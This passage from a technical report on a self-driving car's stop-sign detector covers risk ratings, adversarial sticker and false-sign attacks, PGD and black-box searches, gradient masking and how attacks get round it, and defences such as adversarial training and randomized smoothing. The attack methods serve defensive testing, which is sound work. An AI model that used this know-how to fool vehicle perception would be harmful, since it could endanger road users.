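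Lautenbach and colleagues report that assessment teams argue at length about the window-of-opportunity factor and reach inconsistent results. The paper adopts a proposal to split the factor into how close the attacker has to get and how long he has access. The split helps with the sticker, since the attacker needs only a few minutes at the sign and the sticker keeps working after he leaves.

Another of their proposals fits camera systems badly. To save time, they suggest a first screening that rates attacks requiring physical access as low threats and remote attacks as high threats. Putting stickers on a street sign requires physical access to the sign but not to the car, so a team that overlooked this difference would rate sticker attacks as low threats.

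### Secrecy, transfer and the rating

The sticker rating depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the attacker's preparation. Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Assumption about the stickers | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published design works without a test car | 11 | High | Critical |
| An expert needs a month and a test car | 15 | Medium | High |
| He also needs the weights, which are confidential | 22 | Low | Medium |
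| He needs no weights but six months of trials | 28 | Very low | Low |

According to Xie and Wang, companies in practice reduce risks rated Medium or above. One judgement about time can therefore determine whether anyone tests the detector against stickers.

When several routes lead to the same threat, the analyst has to rate the threat by the easiest one. If stickers designed on a public model transfer to the car, the attacker doesn't need the car's confidential weights, and their secrecy earns no points. In Wang and colleagues' test of four production cars, transfer usually failed but worked reliably against one carmaker's secret model. To claim the seven points for confidential weights, a developer would therefore need evidence that transferred attacks fail on the particular car being assessed, including attacks that someone has screened and improved.

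The attacker can also learn from the car's responses. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If an attacker showed a parked car one printed or displayed sign a minute, 1,000 trials would take about 17 hours. This estimate is rough, because those attacks alter digital images and a car that stores signs might not give a new response every minute. Still, it gives no reason to assume that the trials must take months.

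The model may not stay secret either. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) warn in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* that someone with access to a vehicle could extract details of its model. If the weights became public, an expert might need only a week, a printer and a few minutes at the sign. The total would fall to 8, and the risk would rise to Critical for every vehicle that runs the same model. This is another reason to test against an attacker with full knowledge, as Carlini and colleagues advise, even where the rating assumes less knowledge.

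### Why likelihood is hard to state

None of these totals is a probability. UL's *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice*, guidance from a testing and certification company, explains that the standard leaves out the intruder and his motivation and considers only whether an attack is technically possible. A High rating means that an attack would be easy, but it doesn't measure how many people will try it, so an engineer can't multiply it by the number of junctions on a route as he could a lamp's failure rate.

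A threat model that leaves out attackers' motivation can misjudge how many attacks to expect, because motivation can change that number quickly. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits that governments had introduced during the pandemic. An estimate based on the previous year's attempts would have been little use. Attackers also respond to defences and to each other's publications. Wooderson and colleagues add that a carmaker has limited time to find weaknesses before production, whereas attackers have the vehicle's whole lifetime and may need to succeed only once.

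Even so, some decisions require at least a rough view of frequency. Suppose that a hardened detector makes more errors on unaltered signs, by an amount c, but fewer errors on attacked signs, by an amount g. If a share p of all signs carries the attack, hardening reduces the total number of errors only if

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

For example, suppose hardening causes one extra miss per 1,000 unaltered signs and cuts the miss rate on stickered signs from 90% to 40%. The hardened detector then misses more signs overall if the share of signs with such stickers is below a threshold of 0.001/0.501, or about one in 500. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for image classifiers, in which attacks had to make up at least 7.1% of cases before a particular hardened model was worth using.

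The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which favours the plain detector. Ordinary misses are spread over many junctions, but an attacker can choose a junction where a miss is likely to kill someone. The developer can't estimate p well, but can calculate the threshold and check whether a plausible p is close to it.

### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer and colleagues object to research on subtle changes to stop signs because an attacker who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These attacks take no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so self-driving cars have to handle these cases anyway. Gilmer and colleagues add that making a detector more robust to tiny changes is not obviously desirable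 if it then reads ordinary signs less well.

The illustrative ratings support the objection, since the bag is rated Critical and the stickers only High. The objection holds if an attacker wants to cause a crash at one junction and doesn't mind who notices. Hardening the detector against stickers would not stop him, because he could use a bag instead.

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a reason to put stickers on a stop sign rather than remove it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. A missing sign endangers every driver, and someone is likely to report it. Human drivers still stop at a sign with a few stickers and see nothing urgent, so the attack could last for weeks and affect only automated vehicles.

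Another reply is that the attack can be repeated across a fleet. In a separate passage giving his own view, Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, argues that for security the number of errors a model makes usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. MITRE likewise notes that an attacker may check an attack once and then use it against many devices running the same model. One expert could design the stickers and send the file to people who know nothing about machine learning. This reply is less convincing for hiding attacks, because those people could put bags over signs just as easily. Repetition makes stickers more dangerous than bags mainly because stickers can stay up at many junctions at once without anyone reacting.

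The objection applies less well to appearing attacks, since removing a sign can't make a car brake on an open road. The crude alternative is to display a copy of a stop sign. Human drivers would also stop for a copy placed by the road, and might report it. People would ignore a copy printed on a T-shirt, but a detector might not, which is why Gilmer and colleagues include such shirts among the ordinary situations that a self-driving car must handle.

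The answer also depends on whether people are checking. Gilmer and colleagues expect an impostor facing face recognition at a guarded entrance to choose a disguise that also fools the guard, rather than patterned glasses that fool only the machine. Some objects also can't be removed. An attacker who wants a car to fail to detect a pedestrian on a crossing has no equivalent of the bag that would leave the pedestrian in place and look normal to other drivers.

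For stop signs, the objection is most useful as a design guide. A vehicle that stops correctly when the sign is missing will also stop when stickers hide the sign, provided the vehicle doesn't rely on the same camera image to identify the junction.

### Starting from the hazard instead

A TARA works from assets and attack routes towards harm, whereas STPA-Sec starts with the harm and works back to its causes. STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, to deliberate attacks. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent, draws which component controls what, and then asks how each control action could become unsafe. The analyst looks for causes, accidental or deliberate, only after these steps.

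For the stop-sign example, the control action is the command to brake. STPA-Sec examines four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The vehicle does not brake although there is a stop sign.
- It brakes hard although there is none.
- It brakes too late to stop at the line.
- It stops braking too soon and rolls into the junction.

Each failure has several possible causes. The vehicle may fail to brake because of stickers, a bag, fog, a frozen recognition system or a map error. All of these give the decision component false information about the road and lead to the same design constraint, that the vehicle must not enter the junction merely because the database contains no stop sign. An analyst who lists attacks on the detector one by one could easily miss this constraint. Late braking is also easy to miss in a list of assets, since every image and database entry may be correct but arrive too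 late.

STPA-Sec finds causes without estimating their likelihood, which suits deliberate acts. But it doesn't rank those causes, and a team with a limited budget must still choose between defending against stickers and securing the diagnostic port. The two methods combine well if the team bases its damage scenarios on the unsafe control actions, then rates the routes to each scenario by the effort an attacker would need.

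### Treating or accepting each risk

Xie and Wang give four options for each risk: reduce it, avoid it by giving up the activity that causes it, transfer it to another party, or accept it. Avoidance could mean limiting the vehicle to roads where a checked map shows every stop junction. Transfer usually means insurance, which pays for an injury but doesn't prevent it, so transfer is a poor substitute for reducing a risk to road users.

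Where the team decides to reduce a risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal and derives requirements from it. For the first damage scenario the goal might be that the vehicle stops at stop junctions even if someone has altered or covered the sign. Applied to the example, the decisions could look like this:

| Route | Decision | Resulting requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Bag over the sign, or sign removed | Reduce | **Redundancy:** a source other than the camera, such as a map, tells the vehicle where to stop. **Test:** approaches with no visible sign. |
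| Stickers | Reduce | **Test:** whole approaches from 80 metres, with stickers designed by someone who knows the detector fully. **Redundancy:** as for the covered sign. |
| Printed false sign | Reduce | **Monitor:** compare a reported sign with the map and road layout before braking hard. **Test:** false signs at distances where the vehicle would still act on them. |
| Projected light | Reduce | **Test:** approaches at dusk and at night with light on the sign. **Monitor:** flag abrupt changes in the sign's brightness or colour. |
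| Altered camera feed | Accept | **Test:** specialists try to reach the camera data through the vehicle's ports and networks, to check the reasons for acceptance. |

ATLAS also recommends using several types of sensor against attackers with physical access, according to PromptRiskDB. For a stop sign, this helps only if the other sensor provides relevant information. Radar, for example, can detect a metal plate by the road but can't read the word on it.

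Each row needs enough detail for a tester to work from. The row for the stickers could read: "An expert who has a car of the same model for a month, but no access to the weights, puts stickers on up to a fifth of one stop sign. Drivers can still read the sign. The expert aims to keep the sign out of the object database until the vehicle can no longer stop before the line." A tester can work out from this the size of the stickers, the range of distances and what counts as a failure. None of these can be worked out from "The system shall resist adversarial attacks."

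Lautenbach and colleagues explain that the standard requires a written cybersecurity claim for every risk that a company accepts or shares, and the safety case must later support that claim. For the camera feed, the claim might be that nobody can alter the images without spending a long time inside the vehicle. The claim is false if an attacker can reach the same software remotely, for instance through an update. The impact scale doesn't show how much worse a remote attack would be, because it gives 1,000 points for a single death and has no higher level for an attack on thousands of vehicles at once.

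## How is robustness tested against an attacker who adapts?

The threat model for the stop-sign detector describes an expert who covers up to a fifth of one sign with stickers to keep the sign out of the object database until it is too late for the vehicle to stop. To test the detector, the developer's team has to attack it as this expert would. The result depends on the team's skill as well as on the detector, because a clumsy attack makes any system look robust. Much of the work in a test campaign goes into showing that the attacks were good enough for their failure to count as evidence of robustness.

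### Turning the threat model into a search

The team starts with the set S of permitted changes. Here S contains every printable pattern that covers at most a fifth of the sign's face and leaves the word readable. Software can enforce the area limit, but people have to judge whether a driver could still read the sign.

The team also has to work out where the stickers must be effective. Suppose the vehicle reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it needs about 26 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the sign enters the database after that point. The stickers must therefore hide the sign from 80 metres to 26 metres before the line, a distance the vehicle covers in about 3.9 seconds. The attack still succeeds if the detector first finds the sign at 15 metres.

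The usual tool for finding such a pattern is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a change d step by step. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, give a rule for each step that amounts to

$$d_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_S\big(d_k + r\,\nabla_d L(\theta,\, x + d_k,\, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇L measures how strongly the loss L responds to each pixel value, and r is the step size. Proj_S replaces the result with the nearest permitted change. For a sticker, it removes any change outside the sticker's area. For a per-pixel limit ε, it reduces any larger change to ε. With a per-pixel limit, testers usually keep only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves by r at each step. With ε = 8/255 and r = 2/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there while the search adjusts other pixels.

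To find stickers that work throughout the approach, the team looks for the pattern that does best on average over many views:

$$\max_{d \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+d),\, y)\big]$$

Here t is one random view of the sign, and T describes how distance, angle, lighting, blur and printing errors vary. At every step the program draws a sample of views, calculates the gradient for each and averages the gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this method, called expectation over transformation, against classifiers that alter their input at random, and the calculation is the same when the randomness comes from conditions on the road.

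The choice of T matters as much as the choice of S. If most of the simulated views are close-ups, the search will produce stickers that work at close range. A good average can also conceal a gap. Stickers that hide the sign for three-quarters of the 3.9 seconds may still leave it visible for about a second at a stretch, which was long enough for three of the production cars described earlier to store a sign. The team should therefore also score its stickers over whole approaches.

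The team next runs black-box attacks, which represent an attacker without the weights and provide a check on the gradient attack. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Meyers and colleagues tested, needs only the model's final label. It finds an image on the border between two labels, makes small random changes to estimate which direction leads towards the wrong label, takes a step that way and repeats. The team also tries transfer attacks, in which it designs stickers to fool other detectors and then tests them on its own.

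The basic result is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under a stated attack with a stated limit. When a team runs several attacks, it should count an image as correct only if the image survives all of them. Suppose one attack defeats images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another defeats images 31 to 70. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but only 30 images survive both, so the combined figure is 30%. That figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might defeat some of those 30.

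### From image files to a moving vehicle

An attack on image files is cheap enough to run on thousands of pictures, but it leaves out the printer, the camera and everything that the vehicle does after detection. A campaign adds these in stages:

| Stage | What the team counts | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Image files | Images in which the detector still finds the sign | Whether the pattern survives printing and movement |
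| Simulated approaches | Approaches in which the sign enters the database in time | Whether the simulator reproduces the ink, light and camera |
| Printed stickers, real camera | The same, on a test road | Whether the vehicle would act on the detection |
| Whole vehicle | Approaches in which the vehicle stops before the line | Other junctions, weather and attacks |

The last stage measures system-level attack success, the share of attacked approaches in which the vehicle breaks its safety requirement. The team also needs a baseline from unaltered signs. If the vehicle runs 2 of 100 unaltered signs and 30 of 100 stickered ones, the stickers account for about 28 percentage points of the 30% failure rate.

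Robust accuracy can understate or overstate how well the whole system resists attack. A vehicle whose detector misses a stop sign may still stop every time because it also knows the junction from a map. Conversely, a detector may find the sign in most frames but too late for the vehicle to stop.

If an attack fails at one stage, the team should return to an earlier one. For example, if printed stickers look paler than the simulated ones and stop working, the team can add the measured colour loss to T and search again. The attacker in the threat model has a month and a test car, so he could do the same.

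### How weak attacks flatter a defence

PGD works only if the gradient points in a useful direction. Suppose the developer adds a filter that rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the detector sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never changes the image. The test would find no successful attack, even though a somewhat larger change would pass through the filter. Researchers call this gradient masking. Developers can cause it without meaning to deceive anyone, since a camera system may clean up its images for good reasons.

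Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, accepted in 2018. The designers claimed that each withstood white-box attackers, but seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks that stayed within the designers' own limits defeated six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing it to 55%. The stronger of the two remaining defences, the training on adversarial examples proposed by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

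The new attacks dealt with three causes of masking:

- **A step that breaks the gradient**, such as the rounding filter. The attacker runs the real filter on the image, but calculates the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. The direction is slightly wrong, yet good enough over many steps.
- **Randomness in the defence.** He averages the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation.
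- **A long chain of repeated calculations**, which makes gradients vanish or explode. He rewrites the problem in other variables so that the search can bypass the chain.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a test has run into masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
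- An attack without any limit on the change falls short of 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker could paint over the whole sign.
- Random changes produce failures where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger limit barely increases the success rate.

Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the test, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the test is sound. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list cannot be conclusive because it doesn't describe every case of masking.

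Designers responded to such failures by testing with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, adds that adaptive attacks have succeeded even against some defences that come with a proof.

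In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Meyers and colleagues cite Croce and Hein's work as showing that most defences do worse against attacks their designers had not tried. A fixed set prevents a team from choosing weak settings, deliberately or by accident, but it can't be tailored to a new defence. It makes sense as a minimum test, with the slow work of designing an attack by hand needed only if the detector withstands it.

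For the stop-sign detector, this means attacking the whole chain from camera frame to database. If a filter picks one of several smoothing strengths at random, the search should average over them. If the software rejects images that look suspicious, the search should penalise patterns that trigger a rejection. The team should record what it tried and when it stopped, because otherwise an assessor can't tell whether the attacks failed because the detector is strong or because the team gave up too early. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until the search converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

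Testing against one attacker is rarely enough. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, to see whether defences that fail against an attacker with full knowledge might still be useful against a weaker one. In the stop-sign example, the team could report the attack's success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 trials on the hired car. The developer would then see how quickly the protection weakens and which assumption in the threat model it depends on.

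Work from 2025 gives little reason to relax these demands. In two evaluations described earlier, which reached the later stages of a campaign, false signs used against production cars and written commands used against a robotic vehicle both had high success rates. On the digital side, Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how a model performs against real attacks. Meyers also finds that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the task, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders.

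### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the team runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
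|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A single failure is costly. With one failure, the team needs 473 trials instead of about 300 to keep the limit at 1%.

Thirty million approaches of 80 metres at 50 km/h would take about five and a half years if run back to back. A thousand simulators running in real time could finish them in two days, but a test track that manages 100 approaches a day would need more than 800 years. Evidence for low failure rates therefore has to come mostly from simulation, and its reliability is limited by the simulator's accuracy.

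The arithmetic assumes independent trials, so the team has to decide what counts as a trial. Two approaches filmed at 30 frames per second supply about 340 frames. Counting each frame as a trial would give a limit below 1%, but two successful approaches support only a limit of 78%. Repeating an approach with the same sign, sticker and light adds less evidence than an approach under new conditions.

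The limit also applies only to the kind of trial the team sampled. Suppose the team generates 300 sticker designs and none works. It may conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of that generator's designs work. But an attacker doesn't pick a design at random. Morgulis and colleagues screened about 1,500 candidate signs before they printed any. If one design in a thousand works, which 300 trials can't rule out, an attacker who can screen 1,500 designs on the target detector has a better than three-in-four chance of finding one that works.

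An attacker may also invent a method that the generator doesn't contain. If a tester ran PGD against the rounding filter 30 million times, every attack would fail. The statistics would be correct, but the first attack designed to work around the filter could still succeed.

### Is the failure rate under attack an upper bound?

Meyers and colleagues estimate that demonstrating very low failure rates takes between 10⁷ and 10¹² test samples, which is impractical after every software change. They suggest attacking a small number of images instead and using the resulting failure rate to estimate the upper bound on failures in service. They argue that dust, lens flare and sensor faults can all disturb an image, and that a deliberate attack shows the worst that such disturbances could do.

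Meyers and colleagues tested defences on a simple network for handwritten digits and on a version of ResNet, a widely used classifier design, for small colour photographs. They combined eight attacks with a range of defences and settings, and ran each attack on 100 images with 10 steps. No defence helped against every attack, and all of the defences reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The DeepFool attack could corrupt 80% of the images within the permitted limit. The researchers conclude that every configuration they tested falls far short of safety-critical levels.

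The failure rate in ordinary service can exceed the rate that testers measure under attack, so the measured rate isn't an upper bound. Testers may not find every permitted change that makes the system fail. If such changes exist for 80 images out of 100, testers might find them for only 60, while thick fog defeats 70. The worst case of 80 is itself an upper bound on the service rate only if ordinary disturbances stay within the permitted changes, and fog and snow may alter an image by far more. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their limitations, where they write that their attacks are not provably optimal and at best underestimate the failure rate.

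To reject a model, an engineer needs a lower bound on its failure rate that exceeds the permitted rate. Even a valid upper bound is not enough, because a rate known only to be below ten failures an hour could be one in a million hours. Meyers and colleagues do provide a lower bound by reporting that the failure rate on unaltered images, roughly 10⁻⁴ per second, is also far too high.

That figure is the number of errors divided by computing time, but the relevant figure for a road vehicle is dangerous failures per hour of driving. It corresponds to 0.04% wrong answers on the digits, which equals 10⁻⁴ per second only if the model handles one image every four seconds. Meyers and colleagues point out that faster hardware raises the rate, since the model then makes more errors each second. Computing time also doesn't determine how often an attack causes failures on the road, because an attacker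 may spend a week computing one sticker that works for months, or compute a million stickers and never put one up.

The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that these models can't be claimed to withstand the tested changes. An attack gives a lower bound on how many images can be made to fail, so if ten steps are enough to make most of them fail, a better attack will make at least as many fail.

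HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels, did better than several attacks with more information. Meyers and colleagues infer that an attacker's extra knowledge matters little once computation is taken into account. But Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign. The gradient attacks ran for only 10 steps, so they may have been too weak.

### What IEC 61508 requires

Meyers and colleagues take their safety-critical levels from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (Lundteigen, 2026) reproduces the failure limits for each level. For functions needed less than once a year, the standard limits the average probability of failure per demand. For functions needed more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per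 hour.

| Level | Standard, per demand | Meyers and colleagues, "on-demand" | Standard, per hour | Standard, converted to seconds | Meyers and colleagues, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.8×10⁻¹⁰ to 2.8×10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 2.8×10⁻¹³ to 2.8×10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² |

The continuous column is roughly right, though about three times too strict. The on-demand column is 10,000 times too strict. Somebody seems to have converted a probability per demand from hours to seconds, although such a probability has no unit of time. The mistake doesn't affect the stop-sign detector, because it encounters far more than one stop sign a year and so falls under the hourly limits.

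The standard has no general rule against using levels 1 and 2 in safety-critical systems, although Meyers and colleagues describe them as generally unacceptable there. The required level depends on how much risk the function must remove after other measures have reduced it. In an example from the IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years. A level 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 extends this to about 800 years.

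Their claim that each component must comply alone led them to leave out defences that use a second model to detect attacks, and it would rule out much of what a vehicle designer can do about a weak detector. But according to IEC, an integrity level is a property of a safety function, which runs from the sensor through the logic to the device that acts. Omron's *Suppliers Are Quoting That Their Products Conform To IEC 61508*, a support page from a maker of industrial controls, likewise explains that the level doesn't apply directly to single components, which must together meet the function's target.

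The claim is partly true for a single chain. Schneider Electric, another manufacturer, explains in *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* that engineers add up the hourly rates along the chain and compare the sum with the limit. Level 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A camera at 1×10⁻⁷, a detector at 6×10⁻⁷ and a braking unit at 2×10⁻⁷ add up to 9×10⁻⁷, which meets level 2. A detector at 2×10⁻⁶ would exceed the limit by itself, so the function would miss level 2 without a second channel. A chain can also miss level 2 when every part meets it separately, since three parts at 6×10⁻⁷ each add up to 1.8×10⁻⁶.

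An hourly rate is an awkward measure of attacks. IEC distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, such as software errors and wrong specifications. A sticker that fools one car will tend to fool every car with the same software in the same situation, so the resulting failure is much more like a systematic one. Lundteigen notes that the numerical measures don't cover all types of failure. This is one reason the standard also ties each level to requirements for design, software development and working procedures.

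### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* offers a more careful route from robustness tests to a failure rate in service. It divides all possible images into small cells, each small enough for every image in it to have the same correct label. The probability λ that the model gets the next image wrong is then

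$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i$$

where w_i is the probability that the next image falls into cell i, and λ_i is the share of that cell that the model gets wrong. The method estimates the weights from data collected in use and the λ_i by sampling changed images within each cell.

On a simple artificial dataset, a plain average over the cells gave a failure rate of 0.30%. Weighting the cells by how common their inputs were raised the rate to 0.49%, because the errors clustered where inputs were common. The researchers also applied the method to a small ground robot that detects five traffic signs, including a stop sign. A version of the detector hardened against small image changes had an average precision of about 0.81 on unaltered images, compared with 0.98 for the unhardened version. This loss may outweigh the gain in robustness.

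The weights only make sense if past data show what the model will meet in future. The researchers assume this and admit that it may not hold in practice, because developers often collect training data in balanced proportions. An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. Take three invented groups of images:

| Images | Share in normal use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% |
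| Worn signs | 1.99% | 2% | 0.040% |
| Signs with hiding stickers | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.15%, and the stickers hardly matter. If attackers raise the share of stickered signs to 1%, the overall rate rises to about 1.0%, although the detector hasn't changed. At a junction with stickered signs, every approaching car meets them, and the failure rate is 90%.

The failure rate estimated within each cell also does not hold against an attacker who controls pixel values. The method assumes that all images in a cell are equally likely, so a cell in which one image in a million fails adds almost nothing to the overall estimate. But the attacker can search for that one image, so the cell counts as a complete failure against such an attacker.

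A sign covered with stickers may fall into a cell for which the developer has no data. The basic version of the method then treats the model's most common answer in that cell as correct, so if the detector consistently misses the sign, those misses count as correct answers. For such images, the team has to supply the right label itself and state the weight as an assumption taken from the threat model.

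## How far can the model be hardened, and what can be proved?

If stickers defeat the stop-sign detector in testing, its developer can train the detector on such attacks or process the camera images to reduce the stickers' effect. Repeated tests may still miss an attack that nobody has thought of. For some kinds of image change, the developer can also produce a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no attack of that kind works on a given image.

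### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d \in S} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst permitted change d. The outer minimum is the developer's search for weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average over the training images. Training alternates between the two by running several steps of PGD on each image in a batch, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

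Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training. It calculates eleven gradients per batch, ten for the attack and one for the weights, while ordinary training calculates only one.

PGD may also miss the strongest attack, so training loss can be low because attacks have become harder to find rather than because the model is robust. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and often measured robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the original claim.

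RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models by their accuracy on unaltered images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The last column averages over all the hardened models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

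| Dataset and limit | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Average accuracy lost through hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

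All four leading models use MeanSparse, a method from 2024. RobustBench listed nothing newer when Bunzel made the comparison in 2026, so better models may exist elsewhere. The 75% on CIFAR-10 is progress from 2018, when Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for the best defence they tested. But an attacker who shifts each pixel value by about 3% of the brightness range can still make the best model fail on a quarter of the images.

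On average, the 30 hardened ImageNet models lose 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and classify 46.7% of attacked images correctly. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, then by the threat model's rule p > c/(c + g), hardening reduces the total number of errors only if attackers alter more than 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of all images. No plausible attacker alters 15% of the stop signs on a route, so to justify hardening, the developer would have to argue that failures under attack are much more harmful than ordinary ones. Hardened detectors can also lose accuracy on unaltered images, as the traffic-sign detector on the ground robot did.

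The protection also depends on the set S used in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model trained on examples from particular attacks can overfit to those types of attack. The training optimizes the model to resist only changes within S. A sticker that changes pixel values by half the brightness range makes a change about 32 times the ImageNet limit of 4/255, so the 62% in the table does not show how well a model resists such stickers.

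### Sticker defences for detectors

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested eleven defences against 94 kinds of patch on person detectors. They measured average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Under hiding attacks, eleven undefended detectors averaged 31 out of 100.

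Adyolo, one of the defences, uses adversarial training that optimises the patches and the defence in turn. After the researchers retrained it on their own collection of patches, it scored between 71 and 79 against kinds of patch in the collection, but only 22 and 38 against two kinds that were not in it. SAC, which finds a patch and removes it from the image, scored 71 and 64 against the same two kinds after retraining. A developer who trains on patches should therefore keep some kinds out of the training data and test on those.

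Several other defences try to remove the patch before the image reaches the detector. The best of them, NutNet, raised the average score from 31 to 77 and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD scored 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres.

Those scores come from attackers who knew the detector but ignored the defence. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks with the defence in mind, they could substantially bypass most of the defences. PAD held up well, which they attribute to its large and complex segmentation model, because attackers have trouble calculating useful gradients through it. They similarly credit the randomness in another defence, DIFFender, for its resistance. These explanations describe gradient masking. Until someone has tried the methods of Athalye and colleagues against PAD and DIFFender, their resistance is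 weak evidence of robustness.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into one with a provable guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) define the new classifier as a vote. The program makes many copies of the image, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. Here s is measured on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

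Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change as long as the total change to the image, measured as $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$, stays below

$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

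The proof works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with s, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f must treat the copies in the overlap the same way in both. Cohen and colleagues worked out the classifier that would lose votes fastest. It divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for this worst classifier, with two labels, a change of size δ leaves the winner with a share of at least

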